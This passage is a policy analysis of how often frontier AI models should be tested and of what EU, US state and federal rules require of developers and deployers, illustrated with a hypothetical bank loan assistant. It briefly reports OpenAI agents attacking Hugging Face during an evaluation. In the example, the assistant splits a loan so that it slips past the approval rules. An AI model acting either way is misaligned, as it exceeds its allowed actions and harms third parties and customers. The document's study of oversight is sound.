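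A general duty could close such gaps, but it would bring back the argument about foreseeability. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the final text did not specify the kinds of harm, officials and courts would have to decide which ones a reasonable developer should have foreseen. *Doughty* shows how narrowly a court can define foreseeable harm.

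*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a more direct way to regulate the unknown. A law could include an "epistemic element", which would treat models that regulators understand well differently from those they do not. US law does this for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already in use, and a company needs clearance to manufacture any substance not on the list. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the regulated category once officials were familiar with its abilities and risks.

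This addresses the concern about unpredicted abilities more directly than any compute threshold does, but it would be hard to apply. Officials would need a procedure for deciding when they know a model well enough. They might also classify a model as familiar too early, because new tools and prompts can bring out abilities long after its release.

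## How often to test under each meaning

Most laws and bills on frontier AI specify what developers must assess in more detail than when they must assess it. The right time to test depends on what could have changed since the last test, which differs between the five meanings of "emergent". A trigger is the event that requires someone to evaluate again, such as a date, an increase in compute or a change to a system.

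### Which trigger suits which reading

If abilities appear in jumps as models scale up, a developer should test each time compute has grown by a fixed multiple, including partway through a training run. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) recommends using compute in roughly this way, as a trigger for further scrutiny and not as the sole basis for regulating a model. Developers usually measure effective compute, which also counts improvements in method. For example, a training method that is twice as efficient doubles the effective compute for the same number of operations.

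If an apparent jump comes from the choice of metric, the developer can track a continuous metric instead, forecast when the score that matters will reach a dangerous level, and schedule a full test shortly before then. This takes fewer full tests, but it depends on the forecast being accurate.

Testers can't track unprogrammed behaviour on a curve, because nobody knows in advance what to measure. They have to run open-ended searches before each release and keep searching while people use the model. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A release test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases on its first day.

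A system-level property can change whenever someone replaces a part or connects a new one, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot with six parts has 15 possible pairs, and replacing one part means retesting the five pairs that include it, as well as the whole system. If each part changes once a month on its own schedule, the system needs 72 rounds of testing a year. Releasing the changes together once a month reduces that to 12.

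A newly arising risk may come from outside the system, for example when criminals get cheaper voice-cloning software. Nothing inside the company prompts a test in such cases, so the company needs scheduled reviews. With yearly reviews, it will notice such a risk about six months late on average, and with quarterly reviews about six weeks late.

A developer can use all these triggers together. But a developer who drops the compute trigger is assuming that the smooth metric will give enough warning.

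### An illustration: one steep curve, three schedules

The following numbers are an illustration, not data from a real model. Suppose a model's success rate on a dangerous task follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of compute, and rises from 10% to 90% while compute grows threefold:

score = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)⁴)

C is compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the score reaches 50%. Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula to reinforcement learning. Here it has a starting score of zero, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness exponent of 4. The exponent is 4 because the score rises from 10% to 90% as compute triples. The odds therefore rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase, and 3⁴ is 81.

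Multiplying compute by r therefore multiplies the odds by r⁴. If the score is 10% on one test and the next test comes after compute has doubled, the odds rise from 1/9 to 16/9, which is a score of 64%.

| Compute between tests | Next score after a reading of 10% | Tests per tenfold growth in compute | Highest score now that keeps the next one at 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 21% | 10.3 | 4.4% |
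| 2 times | 64% | 3.3 | 0.7% |
| 4 times | 97% | 1.7 | 0.04% |

With fourfold spacing, the developer could see a weak ability at one test and near-mastery at the next. The developer was also lucky to get a reading of 10%. If the earlier test had come when the true rate was 1%, the next would have shown 72%, and the developer might have had no sign of the ability before that.

Lowering the alarm level is a hard way to solve the problem, as the last column shows. To be sure of acting before the score passes 10%, a developer who tests at every fourfold increase would have to react to a success rate of 0.04%, or one success in about 2,300 attempts. At that rate, the developer would need about 6,900 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

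Noise can hide real changes between closely spaced tests. On a test with 50 questions, a rise from 10% to 21% is only about one and a half times the typical random error in the difference between the two scores, so the tester could easily dismiss it as chance. More frequent tests therefore need more questions to reduce this error.

Many rules set testing intervals in days. To compare them, suppose that the same ability keeps improving along this curve while the developer's effective compute grows fourfold or tenfold a year. The table shows the score on the next test after a score of 10%.

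| Time between tests | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% | 53% |
| 120 days | 41% | 70% |
| 180 days | 63% | 91% |
| 1 year | 97% | Over 99% |

Testing at a fixed interval in days becomes less safe as progress speeds up. Testing each time compute grows by a fixed multiple gives the same protection at any speed, but it doesn't trigger a test when a model improves through better prompts or tools while its compute stays the same.

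### What a smooth metric saves, and what a wrong forecast costs

Suppose the developer in the illustration wants to act before the success rate reaches 10%. The current rate is about one in 37,000, far too low for an ordinary pass-or-fail test to detect. The developer also has a continuous metric, which gives partial credit for each stage of the task. This metric is now at 20 and has risen by 10 points with every doubling of compute. Earlier experience suggests that the success rate reaches 10% when the metric reaches 50. At that rate of increase, the metric will reach 50 after three more doublings, at eight times the current compute.

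A developer without the metric who tests at every 1.25-fold increase in compute would run nine full tests before that point. The metric could reduce this to two, one at four times the current compute to check the forecast and one at 6.4 times, just before the expected crossing.

Suppose the forecast is wrong, and the success rate reaches 10% at four times the current compute instead of eight. A developer who kept the first check would find the ability at 10%, while one who skipped it and tested only at 6.4 times the current compute would find a success rate of 42%. An error this large is plausible, given the margin of error in the forecasts by Snell and colleagues.

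The check at four times the current compute should include a full test as well as a reading of the metric, because the forecast can fail in two ways. If the metric reads 50 when it should read 40, the reading alone shows that it has risen faster than expected. But if the metric reads 40 as forecast and the model already succeeds 10% of the time, the assumed link between the metric and success was wrong, and only a test of the ability can show that. If the ability arrives later than forecast, the only harm is some wasted tests.

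### The EU Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk and treats evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". Before release, each signatory must write a framework that sets out what will trigger an evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

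The Code has two levels of testing. According to Gilbert + Tobin's timeline, providers run lighter evaluations, which can be automated tests, at trigger points during development. In the same timeline, they complete a full risk assessment before they place the model on the market and again before they update their model report, where they justify the release to regulators. Providers may define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, or which tools it can operate.

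The Code sets no multiple of compute. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes wording, apparently from a draft, that suggested milestones at "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute". On the illustrative curve, the next score would be 64% after a two-fold increase and 97% after a four-fold increase. Leaving the number out lets providers adapt to new evidence, but it also lets a provider space its tests widely and still formally have a trigger.

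Providers must update the model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or companies have built it into new kinds of systems. For their most capable models on the market, providers must also update it at least every six months, unless an exception applies. One of the exceptions is for models whose capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. If users discover a new ability in a model that nobody has modified, a provider might argue that this exception applies, but the discovery could still require an update by undermining the original justification.

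The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties. It does not define "emergent", but open-ended testing best suits unprogrammed behaviour, because a tester looking for a jump in ability with scale already knows which ability to measure. A sample framework from METR (2025) likewise combines open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours with specific trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

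### What the companies promised

The first versions of the large developers' safety policies came closest to requiring tests at each jump in scale. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

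On the illustrative curve, a sixfold increase would take a score from 10% to over 99%. Google DeepMind recognised the general problem and planned to build a safety buffer into its tests to warn it before a model reached a dangerous level. On a curve this steep, the buffer would have to start at a success rate of about one in 12,000. A buffer is much simpler to design around an easier task or a continuous metric, because the score rises earlier.

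The time limits in these policies have a different purpose. Anthropic said it used calendar time for fine-tuning and similar improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. In 2024 it lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) still listed a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months of fine-tuning as Anthropic's triggers for full testing.

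More recent policies rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the doubling rule and applies to new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. Google DeepMind also removed its sixfold figure in 2025. Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026 and planned to publish a risk report every three to six months. According to Fortune (2026), the new policy leaves the company "significantly less constrained by its own rules than before".

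There is a reasonable case for moving away from training compute as the trigger for testing, since it misses much of what models gain from longer reasoning and better tools. But an outsider can easily check a multiple such as "fourfold" if the developer discloses its compute, whereas under terms like "substantial" and "significant" the developer decides whether a test is due.

### Reporting periods in state law

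AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws emphasise transparency, and most of their deadlines are for reports. A developer can meet a reporting deadline by summarising old tests, unless the law or the developer's own framework requires new ones.

California's SB 53 ties some duties to deployment and others to a schedule. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The word "any" means that the clause requires a developer to report the assessments it has made but does not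 by itself set how many it must make. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Illinois went further and required yearly audits by independent third parties, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as the first requirement of its kind. A yearly audit offers little protection against a scale jump, though that is probably not its purpose. Auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so the timing of tests still depends on what the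 developer committed to in it.

Incident reports can reveal unprogrammed behaviour whenever it occurs during use, but only after something has gone wrong. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies and finds that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### The federal and Massachusetts proposals

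The federal *FRONTIER Act* would require the largest developers to submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill also ties testing to changes in deployment by requiring that risk be reassessed after a substantial modification.

The most demanding schedule is in Massachusetts. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets three periods for large frontier developers:

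- an update of the published risk report at least every 180 days
- an evaluation by an independent third party within 30 days of each risk report, and at least every 120 days
- an independent audit of compliance every year

Because the first two periods interact, a developer that publishes reports less often can need more evaluations. A developer that publishes reports on days 0 and 180 needs evaluations by day 30 and between days 180 and 210. These are at least 150 days apart, so it needs another one in between, which makes about four a year. If it published a report every 120 days, three evaluations a year would be enough.

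Each updated report must describe material changes in the models' capabilities since the last report and compare the level of each catastrophic risk with the level reported before. This would reveal a sudden rise, but only when the next scheduled report appears. The reports also cover models that a developer uses only internally, if they are materially more capable than any it has released. Evaluators must assess how far the models can automate AI research. Such automation could shorten the time between model generations.

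The Senate passed its version of the wider economic development bill on 24 July. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* says the Senate proposal requires evaluations every four months, which matches the amendment's 120 days. The House version has no such provisions. According to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by 3 December, and the bill lapses if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

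Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI asked lawmakers to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. The difference between the two schedules is large on the illustrative curve. If compute grows fourfold a year, a model that scores 10% at one check would score 41% after 120 days and 97% after a year. An audit of paperwork might not measure the score.

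### Amodei's waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

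Unlike a testing interval, a waiting period delays one use of the model for a fixed time after training ends. Amodei says the wait is meant to limit how fast AI can speed up AI research, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Testers could use the time to look for unprogrammed behaviour and check whether the new model has made a scale jump. But the wait adds no tests between one model and the next, so it cannot reveal an ability earlier on the curve.

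The wait also still allows other uses of the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and a ban on using a model for capabilities research would not have prevented that evaluation.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,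 Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

These criticisms are about whether the wait allows enough time to make AI safe. For testing a single model, 60 to 90 days would be long compared with the six days that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at OpenAI. Fourteen days would mostly suit automated tests and a short search by experts.

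### The rules compared

The last column of this table is an interpretation. The drafters did not explain their schedules in terms of the five readings.

| Rule or proposal | Main trigger | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, lighter evaluations | Trigger points that the provider defines | Scale jump, if the provider chooses compute; system-level property, if it chooses tools or access |
| EU Code, open-ended testing | Part of a full assessment | Unprogrammed behaviour |
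| Early company policies | Two, four or six times the effective compute | Scale jump |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | New frontier models and significant changes in deployment | Unprogrammed behaviour and system-level property |
| SB 53, transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Unprogrammed behaviour |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Newly arising risk |
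| Illinois audits | Every year | None directly, since auditors check compliance |
| *FRONTIER Act*, reassessment | Substantial modification | System-level property |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Evaluation at least every 120 days | Newly arising risk, with some protection against scale jumps |
| Amodei's wait | The end of training a new frontier model | None directly, since the aim is to slow AI research |

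If emergence is a metric effect, a developer can track a smooth metric and test just before it is forecast to cross a threshold. None of these rules relies mainly on this approach, though Google DeepMind's plan for early-warning tests with a safety buffer comes closest. Regulators have good reason to be cautious about it, because forecasts of specific abilities have a mixed record. They could still ask developers to publish such forecasts alongside their regular tests, which would show over time whether the forecasts deserved more trust.

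### NIST's open question about timing

Official guidance has not settled how often to check AI systems already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants.

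The resulting document lists "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" among its open questions. Participants asked whether events, the passage of time, or both should set the schedule. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The researchers also cite a paper's questions about what should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluators can stop, for example once a company withdraws a model or more powerful models are in use.

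Some participants wanted another kind of trigger, a "deviation threshold". An organisation would record how a system normally performs and review the system whenever its results moved too far from that baseline. This could catch gradual decline or an unannounced change in a component. It would work less well for unprogrammed behaviour that the organisation had not thought to measure. Workshop participants also said that established baselines were lacking.

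People disagree about how often to test partly because they use "emergence" in five different senses. Someone worried about a new component needs a different schedule from someone worried about new kinds of crime, so there is probably no single best interval. The right interval for each meaning also depends on how fast systems change, how good the tests are and how much harm a late discovery would do.

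### The cost of testing and the cost of missing a jump

Frequent testing is becoming more expensive. Inference Magazine argues that the period in which developers could draw out a model's abilities cheaply and quickly is ending. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that agents' long tasks were especially costly to monitor, and that human reviewers added to the cost. Some organisations may avoid monitoring altogether because of the expense. The technology trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) opposed even the yearly audits in an earlier Massachusetts bill because of "significant practical and implementation concerns".

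A simple model, again only an illustration, shows how to compare these costs with the harm from late discovery. Let K be the cost of one round of tests, T the number of days between rounds, Y the average number of days between the arrivals of dangerous abilities, and H the harm per day while an ability goes unnoticed. If every test works, an ability goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the average cost per day is:

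K / T + (H × T) / (2 × Y)

The cost is lowest when the interval between tests, T, equals the square root of 2KY / H. Suppose a round of tests costs $2 million (K), a dangerous ability appears about once every two years (Y, in days), and an unnoticed one does $1 million of harm a day (H). The best interval is then about 54 days. If the harm is $100,000 a day, it is about 171 days. Because of the square root, cutting the cost of a round to a quarter only halves the best interval.

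The quality of the tests matters as much as their frequency. If each test has a 50% chance of missing the ability, independently of the others, the average delay in finding it rises from half an interval to one and a half. A quarterly test of that quality would find an ability after about four and a half months on average, while a perfect test every six months would find it after three. This supports Anthropic's reason for testing less often in 2024, provided that the extra time produced better tests. Repeating a poor test may help even less than the calculation suggests, because testers who use the same prompts and tools each time will keep missing the same things.

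Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by running lightweight automated tests often and saving full evaluations for major events, as the EU Code allows. The lightweight tests then need to be sensitive enough to show when a full evaluation is due, and a continuous metric is more useful for that than a pass-or-fail score.

The formula works only if discovering a harm ends it, so it does not suit irreversible harms. One workshop participant described open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as "impossible to retract". A developer who finds a dangerous ability in such a model a week after release can use further tests to inform people about the danger, but cannot recall the copies. Developers therefore have to complete the full evaluation before release, even if they recently tested an earlier version.

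## What deployers must do under each meaning

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly bind the companies that train the largest models. A bank that only uses such a model, usually through the developer's API, has hardly any duties under them. The bank's duties come from other laws, and most of these depend on what an AI system is for, not on how its abilities arose.

### Using a high-risk system in the EU

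Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems with high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities.

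These duties apply whether or not anyone predicted the problem. But Article 26 requires deployers to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so they can miss problems the instructions don't mention. If the instructions only mention wrong interest rates, a bank could check for those and miss that its chatbot has begun to discourage older customers. The Act also treats a financial institution as meeting the monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

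Article 72 gives the provider the broader task of collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, including data from deployers, for as long as the system is in use. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which directly addresses the system-level meaning of emergence.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that delays telling the provider leaves it less time to report. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A dangerous ability found in testing is not a serious incident if it has not led to any of these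 outcomes.

Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026, the European Union postponed Articles 25 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Articles 72 and 73 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

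Systems already in use by the new dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without these duties. The exemption would continue even if staff discovered an unexpected ability in 2029, because the design would not have changed. A new model inside the system might end the exemption, but the amendment does not specify which changes are significant.

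### When a deployer becomes a provider

A provider has much heavier duties than a deployer. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check before release that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the current text of *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk, a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

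Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Discovering an ability in an unchanged system therefore does not count. Schnurr (2026) works through harder cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one, a retailer uses a vendor's system to rank job applicants, and the vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer, much more accurate version. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. A vendor can therefore reduce later work by describing future updates broadly at the start.

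Surprise comes closest to having a legal effect here. Suppose the vendor's assessment said that it would replace the model every year, and one replacement brings an ability that nobody expected. On a literal reading of Article 3, that is not a substantial modification, because the vendor foresaw the change, even though it didn't foresee the result. Schnurr's account of the related exception for systems that keep learning suggests the opposite, since planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Schnurr's approach seems better, because otherwise a vendor could avoid reassessment with one vague sentence about future updates. Under either approach, an official would compare the new system with the assessment, without needing to decide whether the ability was emergent.

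The definition of substantial modification works less well when several systems depend on one another. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system rates the risk of surgery and a second uses that rating to set alarm levels for patients on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself has not changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, although the risk to patients has changed.

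A company might give a general-purpose AI agent access to its internal systems, and the agent might start comparing job candidates as part of a larger task. Schnurr calls such purposes "emergent", meaning that they come from the agent's behaviour and not from anyone's decision to deploy it for recruitment. This use of the word matches the unprogrammed-behaviour reading. The rule on changed purposes fits this case poorly because it assumes that a person or company modified the purpose.

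A deployer can also become the provider of a new model by modifying an existing one. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, the rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Few deployers will use that much. But fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, can cause emergent misalignment. A company could therefore change a model's general behaviour without coming near the threshold.

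Companies may have to live with some of this uncertainty. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators cannot remove it all in advance, and that a moderate amount helps them learn from practice. That is reasonable for a regulator, but a small company has to decide whether to pay for a new assessment before regulators have learned from practice.

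### Federal agencies and Colorado

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which sets duties for US federal agencies that deploy AI. Rao and colleagues still cited it in March 2026 as the source of agencies' continuous monitoring requirements. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum practices for these systems or stop using them, though limited pilots are exempt and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

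Before deployment, an agency must test the system, assess its impact, and have a review done by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An agency that can't see the code or data must still meet these requirements by other methods, such as querying the service and observing its answers, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. After deployment, the agency must monitor for "unforeseen circumstances" and for changes to the system or to how and where people use it. These monitoring duties cover unprogrammed behaviour, system-level properties and newly arising risks fairly well, without naming any of them.

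Agencies must also reassess a system after a "significant modification", which Vought defines as an update to the system or its conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This test is better than the EU's for detecting surprises because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds, so an update can qualify even if the vendor announced it a year ahead.

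Colorado has moved in the opposite direction, repealing its comprehensive 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must instead make disclosures and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new consumer rights to those in the US law on credit reports, and predicts that companies will rely on AI governance frameworks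 to show that they took reasonable care.

One repealed duty was well suited to unprogrammed behaviour. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that developers would have had to tell deployers and the attorney general about a discrimination risk within 90 days of discovering it. The replacement law gives developers narrower duties. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says that the new law also divides liability according to fault and limits the developer's share to uses that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If a lender found an unadvertised ability in a chatbot and used it to rank borrowers, the developer would probably not share liability.

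The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. The attorney general must issue rules by that date, including rules on what "materially influence" means, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the original law in court, and the federal government has joined the suit. LawFuel reported that a stay on enforcement also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI will file that request only after the state finishes its rules.

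### Who can see what

The five readings of "emergent" differ in who is able to notice the problem, and therefore in who can sensibly do the testing.

| Reading | Who can usually see it first | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scale jump | The developer, which has models of several sizes | Compare the old and new versions on its own tasks |
| Metric effect | The developer, which can rescore its results | Ask for partial-credit scores as well as pass rates |
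| Unprogrammed behaviour | Whoever reads the records of actual use | Read samples of conversations and record complaints |
| System-level property | The deployer, which chose and connected the parts | Test the whole system after every change to a part |
| Newly arising risk | Either, depending on where the risk comes from | Review risks on a fixed schedule and share what it finds |

A deployer usually sees one model at a time, so if its chatbot suddenly gets much better after an update, it can't tell whether the cause was scale, better training data or a new tool the developer added. It also may not be able to check whether the jump comes from the metric, since continuous metrics such as the Brier score need the model's probabilities, and many APIs return only text. The deployer's own pass rate can jump even though the model has improved only gradually, for example if a loan application counts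 as correct only when every step is right. Staff who used to correct most applications may then stop paying attention.

Rare behaviour is hard for a single deployer to recognise. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of harmful advice in one conversation in 100,000. A bank with 2,000 conversations a day would see this about once every 50 days, and might dismiss each case as a fluke. If 500 similar companies used the same model and reported such cases, the developer would hear of about ten a day. Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing about incidents as one of the main obstacles to monitoring. Privacy is one reason, since banks have good reason not to let a supplier read their customers' conversations.

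### A loan assistant in four steps

Suppose a bank in Ireland launches a loan-enquiry assistant in 2028, when the EU's postponed duties apply. The assistant explains interest rates and tells customers which documents they need. The bank built it by accessing a developer's model through an API and adding its own instructions and a tool that searches its brochures.

**The launch.** A provider, under the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. The bank is therefore both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while the developer is the provider of the model. The assistant is not high-risk, because it does not assess anyone's creditworthiness, so the bank does not need a conformity assessment. The bank does have to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine,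 and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. It can read the developer's documentation and test the assistant with typical questions.

Six months later, the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on those models. But Schnurr finds that it largely doesn't specify how companies should notify one another of changes, so the bank may learn of the update from a web page or its own customers.

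If the bank learns about the new version in time, it can run old enquiries through both versions. With 300 enquiries, it has about a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers at least once. It will recognise the behaviour only if somebody reads the answers without deciding beforehand what to look for. A script that checks whether the interest rates are correct would miss almost everything else. The Act requires neither kind of check for a system that isn't high-risk.

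The new model turns out to be good at predicting whether the bank would approve a customer's loan from details the customer mentions. The developer may have seen scores rise on tests of financial reasoning, but it never tested the model on this bank's lending. When customers ask whether they would qualify, the assistant starts to tell them, and it is mostly right. The bank finds out after a few weeks, when an employee reads some of the conversations.

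The ability alone does not make the assistant high-risk, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. If the bank blocks the predictions, its legal position barely changes. If it keeps them because customers like them, or lets advisers use them to decide whom to call back, it can hardly deny that assessing borrowers has become part of the assistant's purpose. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people, and predicting from personal details whether someone will get a loan is very likely profiling.

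The bank could truthfully call the ability emergent, in the sense that neither company intended it. That would explain why the bank did not assess the ability at launch, but it would not excuse the bank from acting once it knew about it.

The bank then connects the assistant to a payments tool that accepts loan applications for up to €1,000. The tool applies fixed approval rules to each application separately and pays out at once if the rules allow it. A customer asks for €1,000. The assistant predicts a refusal and suggests two applications for €500 instead, and the tool approves both. The customer now has a debt that the rules should have prevented.

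The assistant can't lend money by itself, and the software never splits an application, so this is a system-level property. Only the bank can find it beforehand, because it wrote the rules, chose the tool, and could have run the combination with simulated customers. The developer doesn't know the rules and may see only that the assistant sends requests to some tool.

The assistant now influences who gets credit, so it is high-risk, and the bank has a provider's duties. The bank should have completed a conformity assessment before it connected the tool. As a lender, it should also have assessed the effects on customers' fundamental rights. When the bank discovers the split loans, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system. One unaffordable loan may not count as a serious incident, but if the assistant offered to split loans mainly for customers of one ethnic group, the bank would probably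 have to report it. If the bank had bought a finished assistant from a vendor and changed its purpose in this way, Article 25 would have made the bank the provider, and its duties would have been much the same.

Calling the split loans "emergent" doesn't change any of these duties, but how the bank's managers understand the word affects how well the bank fulfils them. If they think emergence happens when models get bigger, they will wait for the developer's test results, which can't reveal the problem. If they think of it as a property of connected parts, they will test the assistant and the payments tool together.

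A US federal agency that used the same assistant for government loans would have to act earlier. Vought's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes applications for government loans, if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. If the assistant was already high-impact at launch, the agency would have to reassess it as soon as the model update made its earlier evaluations misleading, even if nobody had connected a payments tool.

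### Who should bear the burden

Developers have the stronger claim to expertise because they have the model's parameters, the training data and the smaller models in the series, and only they can retrain the model. They can also avoid much duplicated work. If 500 companies each spent €20,000 testing the same model for the same dangerous ability, they would spend €10 million in total, and most would do it badly. A developer could run a far better test once for €1 million and share the results.

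But the developer's test would not cover 500 different sets of tools, rules and customers. Schnurr notes that a provider with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every use of its system. Making developers responsible for those uses would also give them a reason to inspect their customers' data or forbid unusual uses. The deployer decides what to connect to the system and profits from it, so it has the knowledge and a reason to be careful.

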